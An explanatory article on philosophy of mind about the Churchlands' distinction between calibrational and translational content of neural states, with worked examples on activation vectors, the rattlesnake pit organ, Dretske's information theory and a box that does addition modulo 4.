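# Calibrational and translational content: how states of a neural network can be given meaning without a sentence-like inner code

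## Background: inner states, their content and the idea of an inner code

Calibrational content and translational content are two ways of saying what a state inside a brain or a neural network means. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland drew the distinction in the early 1980s. A state's calibrational content is the feature of the environment it reliably indicates under standard conditions, as a thermometer reading indicates temperature. Its translational content is the meaning it gets when someone matches it to the public-language sentence that plays the same role. The distinction grew out of doubt about whether anything in a brain is structured like a sentence.

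### Vehicle and content

When the needle on a car's fuel gauge stands a quarter of the way round the dial, it represents the tank as a quarter full. The needle at that angle is the vehicle, the physical state or structure that carries a meaning. The needle is a strip of plastic, and a current from a sensor in the tank moves it. The content is what the vehicle represents, or how it represents things as being. In this case, the content is that the tank is a quarter full.

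It's easy to confuse a vehicle with its content, and doing so causes trouble. The needle of a fuel gauge has different properties from the petrol it represents. If a row of lit bars replaces the needle, the vehicle changes but the content stays the same. Connecting the same needle to a sensor in the radiator would make the same angle represent a coolant temperature. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle can stand at "full" when the tank is empty. The content is then false, even though nothing is wrong with the needle itself, which sits exactly where the current puts it.

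In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Frances Egan describes mental representations as physical, and so having causal powers, and also as having meaning. Philosophers call this meaning intentionality, or "aboutness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (1999) gives the example of a man who remembers that he is out of coffee. His brain state represents him as being out of coffee, though it contains no coffee or empty jar. Neuroscientists also talk this way about much smaller things, such as a single cell that "represents edges".

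The meaning of a fuel gauge is clear because its manufacturer designed it to track fuel and printed an E and an F on the dial. Brains have no designer, and the designers of artificial networks usually choose the training and let it determine the inner states. In both cases, the content of an inner state has to come from something other than a designer's intentions.

### Propositional attitudes

In everyday talk, we use that-clauses to state the content of people's inner states. A driver believes that the tank is empty, or fears that it is, or hopes that it isn't. Bertrand Russell called such states propositional attitudes: each pairs an attitude, such as believing or wanting, with a proposition, which the that-clause supplies. We tell these states apart mainly by that clause. In his textbook *Matter and Consciousness* (first edition 1984), Paul Churchland points out that there are potentially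 infinitely many beliefs and that they don't each come with a distinctive feeling. The belief that P differs from the belief that Q in the sentence that follows "that".

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Churchland compares these states with measurements in physics. Expressions such as "has a mass of *n* kilograms" are, in his joke, "numerical attitudes". Put a number in for *n* and a definite property results. Put a proposition in for *p* in "believes that *p*" and the same thing happens. The laws of the two subjects also look alike. In physics, anything of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f/m*, and the law holds for every *m* and *f* because it exploits a relation between numbers. Common-sense psychology exploits logical relations between propositions:

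- If *x* fears that *p*, then *x* desires that not-*p*.
- If *x* believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion or distraction, *x* believes that *q*.

A driver who believes that the tank is empty, and that if the tank is empty the car won't start, will normally come to believe that the car won't start. Anyone can predict this without knowing anything about the driver's brain. Churchland calls the body of laws behind such predictions folk psychology. He considers it an empirical theory, which means it could turn out to be false.

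A two-kilogram stone doesn't have the numeral 2 inside it. The number belongs to the system people use to describe the stone. A that-clause might likewise be a handy index for a state that looks nothing like a sentence. So we can't yet infer anything about what is in a believer's head from the fact that people report beliefs with sentences.

### The inner code as a hypothesis

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that thinking consists of operations on inner symbols that have the structure of sentences. Such a system of symbols can be called an inner code. It isn't English or any other language that people speak. On Fodor's account, thinking has this form innately, before a child has learned a word.

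Sentence-like structure means that complex symbols have parts, and that the same parts recur in different symbols. A thinker's symbol for the tank, for example, appears both in the thought that the tank is empty and in the thought that the tank is new. The order of the parts also matters, so the inner sentences for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" differ even though they have the same parts.

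The hypothesis also covers how the symbols are processed. Fodor (1980) holds that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations, roughly their shape and arrangement, and not to their meaning. For example, a simple machine might have a rule to add the string B whenever its store contains a string A and a string of the form "IF A THEN B". It can follow this rule by comparing shapes. If A is the inner sentence for "the tank is empty" and B is the one for "the car won't start", the machine goes through the same steps as the driver. The steps would be the same if the symbols were about the weather.

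Together, these claims would explain why folk psychology works. On this view, to believe that the tank is empty is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, stored so that it functions as a belief rather than a wish. Logical relations between propositions then correspond to relations between inner sentences, and the that-clause in a belief report matches the structure of the inner sentence. This is a disputed empirical hypothesis about what is inside thinkers.

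Even if there is an inner code, that doesn't settle where content comes from. The shape of an inner symbol doesn't make it a symbol for tanks, just as the letters t-a-n-k don't by themselves make the word mean tank. A translator would find the symbols of an inner code easy to match with English, but we would still need to explain what connects them to the world.

### Layers, activation vectors and activation space

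A neural network gives a quite different picture of what the vehicles might be. It consists of units, which are real neurons or simple stand-ins for them. Each unit has a numerical level of activity at any moment, which in a brain might be the neuron's firing rate. Connections run between units, and each has a weight, a number that determines how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. In a brain, the weight depends on such things as how much transmitter a synapse releases and how many receptors are on the receiving side. A unit's total input is the sum of its incoming signals, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. A rule then turns this total into the unit's own activity.

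In the simplest arrangement, the units form layers. An input layer takes in signals from outside, and an output layer drives whatever the network controls. Any layer in between is called hidden because its units have no direct contact with the outside.

A network small enough to work out by hand has two input units and three hidden units. Suppose that hidden unit 1 has weights 1 and 0.5 on its connections from the two inputs, unit 2 has weights 0.5 and −1, and unit 3 has weights 0.25 and 1. Let the rule be that a unit's activity equals its total input, or zero if the total is negative. For an input of (0.8, 0.2) the arithmetic is:

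- Unit 1: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9
- Unit 2: 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- Unit 3: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

The list (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) is the hidden layer's activation vector, which gives the activity levels of all its units at one moment, in a fixed order. Every activation vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each unit, so three in this case. The table adds two more inputs and gives the straight-line distance of each point from the first.

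| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.8, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B: (0.7, 0.3) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| C: (0.1, 0.9) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.925 | 0.66 |

A and B lie close together, and C lies well away from both. These distances affect what the network does. If an output unit is added with weights 1, 0 and −1 from the three hidden units, its activity is 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0 for C. The network therefore treats A and B similarly, and an engineer could see why by looking only at the hidden layer.

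The weights in this example are arbitrary. In practice, a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inputs that a trained network has learned to group together produce activation vectors that cluster in one region of the space. The weights persist from one input to the next, while the activation vectors change with each input. A layer in a large artificial network has thousands of units, so the space is impossible to picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

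It hardly makes sense to ask which number in the vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) is the subject of a sentence and which is the verb. A big network may still have something like sentence structure spread across its units, which a glance at the numbers wouldn't reveal. But a list of activity levels has no words or grammar marked in it, so a reader who wants to know what the vector means needs a method for assigning content to it.

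### The Churchlands' project from 1979 to 1983

In *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979), Paul Churchland held that a term gets its meaning from its place in the network of sentences of the whole language. His 1981 paper on propositional attitudes defends eliminative materialism, the thesis that folk psychology is a radically false theory which a finished neuroscience will displace. He argues that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how anyone catches a ball on the run, that it has barely advanced since Sophocles, and that its categories don't connect with those of biology. He concedes that these failures don't yet show the theory to be false, and asks only that readers take the possibility seriously. His objection to modelling the elements of all cognition on the elements of language bears more directly on content. He points out that a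 brain learns language late, when it is already capable of vigorous cognitive activity, and that infants and animals learn a great deal without it. As one alternative, which he admits is speculative, he imagines brain states as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, with a spoken sentence as a one-dimensional projection of such a solid.

Without a sentence-like inner code, we lose the usual way of saying what an inner state is about. If "believes that the tank is empty" doesn't describe a state of the driver's brain, the that-clause can't give the meaning of any state of that brain, yet the brain is plainly keeping track of the car. The Churchlands addressed how organisms represent the world in *Stalking the Wild Epistemic Engine*, a joint paper published in *Noûs* in March 1983 and discussed at a symposium in Chicago that April. Ausonio Marras summarizes one of its charges in *The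 Churchlands on Methodological Solipsism and Computational Psychology* (1985), a reworking of his reply at the symposium. The charge is that computational psychology of Fodor's kind can't explain how organisms represent the world and "hook up to" it, because it explains thinking by the formal properties of inner symbols and leaves out the environment, a policy called "methodological solipsism". Marras thought the charge too strong, because a psychologist who accepts the policy can still appeal to "narrow" content. Activation vectors became central to Paul Churchland's arguments only later in the 1980s, so the distinction between calibrational and translational content doesn't depend on them.

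A theory can reject inner sentences and still hold that mental states are about things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Bickle expects neuroscience to revise folk psychology heavily without abolishing it. He thinks common sense is often right about what a mental state is about, but wrong to explain this by something linguistic. His position is more cautious than Churchland's in 1981, but it still has to explain how mental states get their content. Nicholas Shea describes the general problem in *Naturalising Representational Content*: a theorist has to say what makes something a representation at all, and what gives it the particular content it has. A designer's intentions answer both questions for the fuel gauge, but there is no such ready answer for a pattern of firing or a point in an activation space. Anyone who rejects inner sentences therefore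 needs some other basis for saying that these states mean something.

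## Calibrational content: a state read like an instrument

Patricia and Paul Churchland proposed that neural states get calibrational content in the same way that instrument readings do. Their 1983 paper, as quoted in Lancaster University's course notes *Intentionality*, bases this content on "reliable, regular, standardised relations obtaining between specific neural responses" and types of states of the world. In *Dealing in Futures*, the philosopher Andy Clark turns the idea into a rule, which he credits to the Churchlands' earlier paper *Functionalism, Qualia and Intentionality* (1981). A physical state can have the calibrational content X if it repeatedly and reliably indicates that the feature X is present in the part of the environment the system has access to. In Clark's example, a certain height of a column of red alcohol has the content "temperature 0°C".

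Both wordings tie a state's content to what regularly accompanies states of that kind. A single firing of a neuron has its content because of what firings of that kind usually accompany, so a chance match on one occasion does not affect its content. Neither wording gives a figure for how reliable the relation has to be, although that threshold matters a good deal.

### From thermometers to nervous systems

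A thermometer starts out as a sealed glass tube of alcohol with no marks on it. To calibrate it, the maker stands it in melting ice and finds the top of the column at, say, 2.5 cm. She then moves it to a bath she knows is at 40°C, and the column climbs to 6.5 cm. If the alcohol expands evenly over this range, each degree adds a millimetre, so a column of *h* centimetres corresponds to a temperature of 10 × (*h* − 2.5) degrees. She uses this formula to paint a scale on the glass, with 10°C at 3.5 cm.

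The alcohol rose and fell with the temperature before she painted anything. If she had painted the scale wrongly, people would read off wrong temperatures, but the alcohol would still stand at 3.5 cm at 10°C. On Clark's rule, the height gets its content from its physical dependence on temperature, and the painted scale just lets the user read the temperature without working it out.

The dependence of the column's height on temperature can fail. Dan Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, considers a thermometer that also stands at 3.5 cm at 10°C, but has a small hole in the glass. Once some alcohol leaks out, the column can stand at 3.5 cm at 12°C. So heights match temperatures only under standard conditions, which include an intact tube.

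Ryder notes that perceptual systems also look, at first glance, like measuring devices. Hearing might measure loudness and pitch, and vision might measure where things are and how far they extend. He suggests that even recognizing a tuba could be a measurement. The recognizing system would have regions of a many-dimensional space for "tuba", "trumpet" and "violin", just as a thermometer has marks for 5°, 10° and 15°.

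A thermometer's maker gives it a dependable relation to temperature and marks a scale on it. An animal's brain has no such maker, but evolution and learning set up a dependable relation between its states and the outside world. Snakes whose heat-sensitive cells fired at the wrong times presumably caught fewer mice and left fewer young. Within one lifetime, experience changes the connections between neurons. According to Lancaster University, once an organism has learnt the essential lessons about its environment, its brain states are related to outside events much as the mercury in a thermometer is related to temperature.

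The investigator does the rest of the instrument maker's work by presenting known conditions, recording the responses and charting which state goes with which condition. The animal doesn't need this chart because its nervous system already connects the response to the muscles.

The comparison is a little loose, because a thermometer's maker fits the scale to the alcohol, whereas evolution and learning change the mechanism itself. But history plays no part in Clark's rule. If a neuron came by accident to fire reliably when and only when prey was near, it would have the same calibrational content as one that natural selection had shaped to do so.

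### The pit organ

The Churchlands' own example is the pit organ of rattlesnakes and other pit vipers, which have a small pit on each side of the head, between the eye and the nostril. A thin membrane hangs across the inside of the pit with air on both sides, so it warms quickly when infrared radiation from a warm body falls on it. Nerve endings in the membrane fire faster as it warms and more slowly as it cools. Because the pit has a narrow opening, radiation from different directions lands on different parts of the membrane, roughly as in a pinhole camera. When a mouse runs past, a warm patch moves across the membrane. The signals travel along the trigeminal nerve to the hindbrain and on to the optic tectum, a region of the midbrain where they meet signals from the eyes. They help a rattlesnake strike accurately at a mouse in the dark.

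The philosophical example needs only the overall pattern. In Lancaster University's retelling, the snake has evolved nerve cells that fire when a warm moving thing comes within half a metre. If the cells fire in those circumstances, it seems fair to say they represent the presence of a warm moving thing.

A review question on the same page gives the range as two metres. The discrepancy doesn't affect the definition. To settle the content, someone has to move a warm object back and forth in front of the snake and record when the cells respond, since reflecting on what the snake "really means" won't produce the right distance. The result may well be more complicated than either figure, because a large warm animal far away can heat the membrane as much as a small one nearby.

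### How reliable is "reliably"?

Let F be "a warm moving thing is near" and let S be the response of the cells. The following figures are invented, but they make the notion exact. Suppose that a warm moving thing is near at 2% of moments, so P(F) = 0.02. The cells respond at 95% of those moments, so P(S|F) = 0.95. They also respond at 1% of all other moments, perhaps because the snake has swung its head past a stone that the sun has heated, so P(S|not-F) = 0.01. In 10,000 moments this comes to:

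| | S occurs | S doesn't occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: warm moving thing near | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| not-F: nothing of the kind | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The probability that a warm moving thing is near, given that the cells respond, follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(F|S) = P(S|F) × P(F) / [P(S|F) × P(F) + P(S|not-F) × P(not-F)]

= (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98)

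= 0.019 / 0.0288 ≈ 0.66

The response raises the probability of F from 2% to 66%, a large gain for a hungry snake. But F is absent in about a third of the cases where the cells respond (98 of 288). When the cells are silent, the probability of F falls to about 0.1%.

Whether S "reliably indicates" F depends on the direction of the inference. When a warm moving thing is present, the response follows 95% of the time, but when the response occurs, a warm moving thing is present only 66% of the time. Most people would call the first figure reliable but not the second. The two differ because warm moving things are rare, so even a 1% rate of false alarms produces a lot of them.

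The 66% also depends on where the snake lives. If the same snake lived where warm moving things are near at 20% of moments, P(F|S) would rise to 96%. If they were near at only 0.1% of moments, it would drop to about 9%. An investigator who reports that a response is reliable therefore has to specify the habitat too, much as a thermometer's maker has to assume that the tube is intact.

A 66% chance of a mouse may be enough for the snake. If every strike at a real mouse succeeds, striking on each response benefits the snake on average as long as the harm from a wasted strike is less than about twice the benefit of catching a mouse. A mechanism that fired only when a mouse was certain to be there would miss many mice. This suggests that calibrational content shouldn't require near certainty, at least if the point is to explain how animals get by.

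### Dretske's demand for certainty

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske set out to define the information that a signal carries, which he took to exist objectively, whether or not anyone interprets it. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) restates the definition: a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if the conditional probability that *s* is F, given *r* and *k*, is 1, while given *k* alone it is less than 1. Here *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if the reading makes it certain that there is.

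On Dretske's definition, the snake's response carries the information that a warm moving thing is near only if P(F|S) is 1. Here it is 0.66, so the response doesn't carry that information, even on the 190 occasions when a warm moving thing is near. In a glass tank where mice are the only warm things, false alarms might never happen. P(F|S) would then be 1, and the same response would carry the information.

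Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. One is that a lower threshold would have a consequence for conjunctions that he considers unacceptable. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal made F and G each 0.91 probable. The signal would carry the information that F and the information that G, but it might not carry the information that F and G, because their joint probability could be below 0.9. If F and G are independent given the signal, their joint probability is about 0.83.

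Dretske holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy preserves the original text. He calls this the xerox principle. It fails for any probability threshold below 1, because small uncertainties accumulate along the chain. If each link is 91% reliable and errors never cancel out, a chain of ten links is about 39% reliable.

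His last reason is that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would disconnect information from knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones and someone draws a ball without looking, she doesn't know that it's red. He sees no reason, then, to suppose that she has the information that it's red.

These are good reasons if the aim is to explain knowledge, which was a large part of Dretske's aim. They have less force against calibrational content, because a snake can strike at the right moment without knowing, in any demanding sense, that there is a mouse. The copying argument seems the strongest, since signals in a brain pass through many stages, but an investigator can test the tenth stage directly against mice, as she tested the first, instead of working out its content by multiplying along the chain. The tenth stage may turn out to be much more reliable than 39%, because the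 brain can average out the noise over many neurons.

Dretske acknowledges the opposite worry, that hardly any conditional probabilities may equal 1, in which case hardly any signal carries information. Ryder finds one possible solution in Dretske's early work, which is to require a probability of 1 only under certain "channel conditions", such as the thermometer's tube being intact. Ryder objects that it's hard to choose these conditions without already knowing what the state represents. The right conditions depend on what is being recognized, since recognizing a tuba takes good light and recognizing a star takes darkness.

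Other theorists relax the standard to what Ryder calls "lax" information. On one version, a state represents whatever is most probable given that state. With the figures above, the snake's response would then represent a warm moving thing, since 66% is more than 34%. But in the habitat where warm moving things are near at only 0.1% of moments, most responses would be false alarms. If nearly all the false alarms came from hot stones, the same response in the same snake would represent a hot stone. Ryder remarks that theorists usually don't fully explain how they relax the standard, and this case shows why a fuller explanation would help.

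Dretske's definition also rules out false information, because a state can carry the information that *s* is F only if *s* is F. Calibrational content belongs to a kind of state, so it seems to allow a particular response to be wrong. This is disputed, because one could redescribe the content as "warm moving thing or hot stone", and then responding to a hot stone would not be an error. Dretske explains error in his theory of belief, where a structure acquires the function of carrying a certain kind of information during learning and may later fail to perform it.

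Whatever the threshold, his requirement that a correlation be more than coincidence is worth keeping. Suppose that, by coincidence, one person dials a number every time a stranger dials another. The ringing of one phone then carries no information about who is calling the other, however perfect the match has been. Likewise, a thermometer in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be at the same temperature, because it would give the same reading if the second room were colder. The Churchlands' "reliable, regular, standardised relations" also need something about the world that maintains them, because a record of past matches isn't enough.

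### Measuring what calibration claims

Neuroscientists often make claims of this sort, for instance that a patch of cortex called the fusiform face area represents faces, but they haven't agreed on what counts as evidence for them. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into four kinds. In the paper's running example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while a machine records her brain activity. Pohl, Walker and colleagues write *s* for the feature of interest (ripeness), *r* for the neural response and *n* for any other feature, such as colour.

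The measures use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, which is high when many values are about equally likely. The mutual information I between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Pohl and colleagues then define:

- Sensitivity, I(*s*;*r*)/H(*s*): how much of the uncertainty about the feature the response removes.
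- Specificity, I(*s*;*r*)/H(*r*): how much of the variation in the response the feature accounts for.
- Invariance, 1 − I(*n*;*r*|*s*)/H(*r*|*s*): how far the response is free of influence from other features once the feature of interest is held fixed.
- Functionality: whether later processing in the brain uses the response as a source of information about the feature.

Each measure with a formula ranges from 0 to 1. In the snake example, *s* is whether a warm moving thing is near and *r* is whether the cells respond. The invented figures give H(*s*) = 0.141 bits, H(*r*) = 0.188 bits and I(*s*;*r*) = 0.103 bits, so sensitivity is 0.73 and specificity is 0.55.

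Medical testing defines "sensitivity" and "specificity" differently. There, sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test detects, which is 95% for the snake, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out, which is 99%. Pohl and colleagues warn against confusing these measures with their own. The pit organ looks superb by the medical measures but only decent by theirs.

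A sensitivity of 1 would mean that anyone could infer the feature from the response without error, which is in effect Dretske's standard applied to every value of the response. Pohl and colleagues don't expect to find a sensitivity of 1 in brains, because representations can be inaccurate. For example, someone who is bad at telling trees apart may often mistake other trees for beeches, but her response may still be more sensitive to tree species than to any other feature.

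Testing for invariance guards against a mistake that is easy to make with a simple calibration chart. If an experimenter uses a variety of apple in which the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones don't, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can avoid this by using apples that can be ripe while still green, and checking whether the response still carries information about ripeness among green apples alone. A snake experiment has the same problem. If every warm object in the laboratory also moves, the experimenter can't tell whether the cells respond to warm moving things or just to warm things. The experiment also needs warm objects that keep still and cool objects that move.

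The same framework shows why finding a feature in a response is fairly weak evidence by itself. Information about the world can be lost along a causal chain but never gained, so sensitivity never rises from one stage to the next. An early visual area therefore contains at least as much information about what an object is as the later areas that depend on it, and a sophisticated enough decoding model can extract it. Specificity and invariance, however, tend to improve at later stages. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which is far along the visual pathway, respond to an object's category largely regardless of which way it is turned.

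Clark's rule does not require functionality. Activity may spill over from one brain area into a neighbouring one that plays no part in the task. The neighbour's activity would then correlate with the feature, so an investigator could read the feature from it even though the animal never does. To rule this out, experimenters have to intervene. Pohl and colleagues cite work in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. The equivalent for the snake would be to stimulate the cells when no prey is present and see whether it strikes.

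All these measures depend on the experimental setup, as Pohl and colleagues stress, and features that occur together in a laboratory may occur separately in the wild. The measures are also hard to estimate for large populations of neurons, because they require whole probability distributions. Even so, they offer several ways to falsify a claim like "these cells are calibrated to warm moving things".

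### No concept and no sentence

On the ordinary causal account of meaning, as Lancaster University presents it, a lion's approach causes a state in a person's brain, which causes the person to move to safety. The state thereby comes to represent the proposition that the lion is approaching. The Churchlands found the causal part promising but thought the account was wrong to assume that states can represent only propositions.

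Calibrational content doesn't depend on that assumption. The phrase "a warm moving thing within half a metre" is the investigator's description. The snake doesn't need a concept of warmth that it could apply to other warm things, or a concept of a metre. Its cells don't need separate parts for "warm" and "moving", just as a thermometer's column of alcohol has no separate parts for "ten" and "degrees". A graph of firing rate against distance would express the content more precisely than the English phrase does.

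Creatures that learn, like us, need a far richer system of representations than this. According to Lancaster University, the Churchlands accept that, but see no reason why vision, hearing and movement control should all represent things in the same way. Some of these systems may be partly language-like, though probably not many.

A calibrated state doesn't have to match an everyday sentence, so its content can be as far from everyday talk as the facts require. Clark asks whether a state could also be calibrated to something inside the system. He describes simulations by Nolfi and Parisi in which each of 100 artificial organisms had two small networks, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher's outputs served as training targets for the student, which controlled movement towards food. All the connection weights were random at first. After each lifetime of 5,000 moves, the 20 organisms that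 had eaten most each produced five offspring, which inherited slightly mutated copies of their parent's starting weights. After about 200 generations, the organisms learned to find food very well. The student's inherited weights were useless for finding food at birth, but if the experimenters replaced them with random ones, the organism failed to learn useful behaviour. Clark concludes that the two networks had evolved to fit each other, and that the innate knowledge in their weights is partly about each other.

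He grants that this isn't calibrational content in any simple sense. The column of alcohol in a thermometer indicates the temperature because its height changes when the temperature does. An organism's inherited weights stay the same whatever happens around it, so within one lifetime they can't indicate anything in the way a thermometer reading does.

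## Translational content: a state matched to a sentence

Translational content depends on how a system's states lead to one another. To find it, an investigator charts these transitions and compares their pattern with the inferences people draw between sentences. If a state has the same place in that pattern as "the tank is empty" has among our inferences, its translational content is that the tank is empty. Calibration doesn't require such a chart, so an investigator can calibrate a snake's heat-sensitive cells without knowing what the rest of its brain does with their signals.

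Let T be a scheme that assigns a public-language sentence to each state of the system. T is a good translation if, whenever states *a* and *b* together lead the system into state *c*, people who accept T(*a*) and T(*b*) would normally infer T(*c*). For example, if T(*a*) is "the tank is empty" and T(*b*) is "if the tank is empty, the car won't start", then T(*c*) should be "the car won't start". The translational content of *a* is what T(*a*) means in the language those people speak.

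So nobody can translate a state on its own. T pairs *a* with "the tank is empty" because of what *a* does in combination with other states, and T has to pair those states with sentences too. The method also assumes the meaning of the public sentence, so learning that a state means the same as "the tank is empty" helps only someone who already understands English.

### Meaning as a place in a network

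Translation needs a theory on which role fixes meaning, because a matching role would be poor evidence of a matching meaning if words got their meanings from the pictures or feelings they call up. Churchland (1999) calls this theory the network theory of meaning in *The Semantical Problem*, the third chapter of *Matter and Consciousness*. His model is the vocabulary of physics, where fully understanding "electric field" means knowing the laws that connect electric fields with charges, magnetic fields and things we can observe. Short definitions such as "the electron is the unit of electricity" give only a small part of a term's meaning and may turn out to be false. Churchland notes that the unit may really be the quark, which has a third of the electron's charge.

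Words for sensations look like an exception, since "pain" seems to get its meaning from how pain feels. Churchland's reply draws on an argument of Wittgenstein's. Suppose someone gives the term "W" a meaning only by attaching it to a sensation she is having now. When she later has another sensation and thinks, "There's another W," she may be misremembering the first one or missing a difference between the two. If "W" has no connection with anything else, such as the sensation's usual causes or effects, she cannot tell a correct use from an incorrect one. Wittgenstein concluded that such a term has no meaning. This encouraged the behaviourists, who tried to define mental terms by publicly observable circumstances and behaviour. Churchland thinks the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a term needs systematic connections with other terms, which can include terms for other mental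 states.

For "pain", these connections are everyday generalizations. People tend to feel pain where their bodies have recently been damaged, to want relief from it, and to wince when it is sudden and sharp. A man who had never felt pain, because of a fault in his nervous system, could learn these generalizations and use the word to explain and predict what other people do. He would be missing something, but Churchland doubts that it is the meaning of the word. Churchland leaves open whether the feel of a sensation contributes slightly to meaning.

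The philosopher Ned Block lists Churchland among the advocates of this approach and applies it to symbols inside the head. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), he defines the conceptual role, or inferential role, of an inner sentence as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other sentences to link sensory input to behavior. This role leaves out many of a symbol's effects. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which covers their effects on human dining but not the amusement they may give to penguins. Similarly, two people can mean the same things by *x* and *y* even if one takes longer to reason from *x* to *y*.

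In Block's main example, a system contains the inner sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". An investigator could find out that the arrow means "if … then" by looking at what happens when this sentence meets others:

- With "FELIX IS A CAT", the system tends to write "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL".
- With "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends not to write "FELIX IS A CAT", and tends to write "FELIX IS NOT A CAT".
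- With the question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?", it tends to start a search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

A symbol that works like this means "if … then", whatever it looks like. Calibration would be little help in interpreting it, because "if … then" doesn't pick out anything in the environment that a symbol could indicate, as "cat" and "animal" do.

Role also explains behaviour we couldn't predict just from what a belief is about. Block compares "I am in danger of being run over" with "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". Both are about the same man when Block says them. But if he thinks he is Napoleon, he could believe the second and stay in the road, so whether he jumps out of the way depends on which sentence he believes. Block doesn't think role is the whole of meaning, and he adds a separate component for reference.

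### A device that adds

Block's argument assumes that thoughts have structure, as Fodor's inner sentences do. Matching roles doesn't always require that. Imagine a box with a store that can be in any one of four states. A lamp on the lid shows the current state by glowing amber, blue, green or red. A cable brings in signals of the same four kinds. When a signal arrives, the store moves to a new state that depends on its present state and on the signal. An engineer finds the box without a manual and tries all 16 combinations:

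| Store | Amber signal | Blue signal | Green signal | Red signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | green | red | amber | blue |
| Blue | red | amber | blue | green |
| Green | amber | blue | green | red |
| Red | blue | green | red | amber |

She suspects that the box is doing addition modulo 4. This is addition on a clock face with only four hours, numbered 0 to 3. When a sum reaches 4 or more, you subtract 4, so 3 + 2 gives 1. To test her idea, she tries to pair the colours with the numbers:

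1. Zero is the only number that changes nothing when you add it. Green is the only colour like that, because a green signal leaves the store as it was. So she reads green as "zero".
2. Apart from zero, two is the only number that gives zero when you add it to itself (2 + 2 = 4, which becomes 0). Amber with amber gives green, so she reads amber as "two".
3. That leaves "one" and "three" for red and blue. She tries red as "one" and blue as "three". Red with red gives amber, and 1 + 1 = 2. Red with amber gives blue, and 1 + 2 = 3. Blue with amber gives red, and 3 + 2 becomes 1.

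All 16 combinations turn out to be correct sums. If T(*x*) is the number she assigns to the colour *x*, and *x* ∘ *y* is the colour that results when a store at *x* receives signal *y*, then for every *x* and *y*:

T(*x* ∘ *y*) = T(*x*) + T(*y*) (mod 4)

Only two of the 24 ways to pair four colours with four numbers meet this condition, the one above and the one that swaps red and blue. Pairing green with "one", for instance, fails because the box would then go from one and one to one.

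The engineer can read a red store as the full sentence "the total is one", not just the word "one", and an amber signal as "add two". The move to blue then matches the inference to "the total is three". She didn't need to know where the signals come from, which could be a turnstile or a child pressing buttons. The green state means "zero" because it plays the same role in the box that zero plays in sums, even though it has no parts that correspond to words.

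The translation also lets her identify mistakes, though a system can make mistakes under a translation only if it gets most things right. Suppose a worn contact causes a red store to stay red one time in a thousand when it receives an amber signal. She can say that the box has made an error, because one plus two isn't one. But if this happened every time, the box's transitions would no longer match addition modulo 4, and she would lose her reason for reading red as "one".

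### One state, two contents

The same state can get different contents from the two methods. Paul Churchland drew a closely related distinction for sensations in 1979, in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind*. Mandik (2006), in *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, reproduces his definitions of two ways in which a sensation can be "of" a property φ, such as being hot:

- Objective intentionality: under normal conditions, a creature has sensations of this kind only when something in its perceptual environment really is φ.
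- Subjective intentionality: under normal conditions, the creature typically responds to sensations of this kind by judging, without any inference, that something is φ.

Objective intentionality is similar to calibrational content, but the words "only when" make it stricter. Hot stones sometimes set off the snake's response, so the response would fail this test unless hot stones counted as abnormal conditions. Subjective intentionality depends on the judgement that a sensation prompts. On the network theory, the terms in that judgement get their meaning from the beliefs that contain them, so subjective intentionality involves translation.

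Mandik illustrates the difference with two friends, George and John, who are having lunch when a man in a realistic gorilla suit runs past. George works in special effects and immediately sees a man in a costume. John sees a gorilla, and still sees one after George explains. According to Mandik, their sensations have the same objective intentionality, because both men's visual systems have states that vary with the distinctive way a man in a gorilla suit moves. John's sensation therefore indicates a man in a suit but prompts the judgement "gorilla". This account works only if a real gorilla would have produced a slightly different sensation in John, a difference he hasn't learned to use.

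Learning can change a state's translational content without changing its calibrational content. Most of us feel a room as warm. Churchland thinks that someone with enough training in physics could directly feel that the mean kinetic energy of the air molecules is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which corresponds to roughly 26°C. The sensation would carry the same information as before the training but prompt a different judgement.

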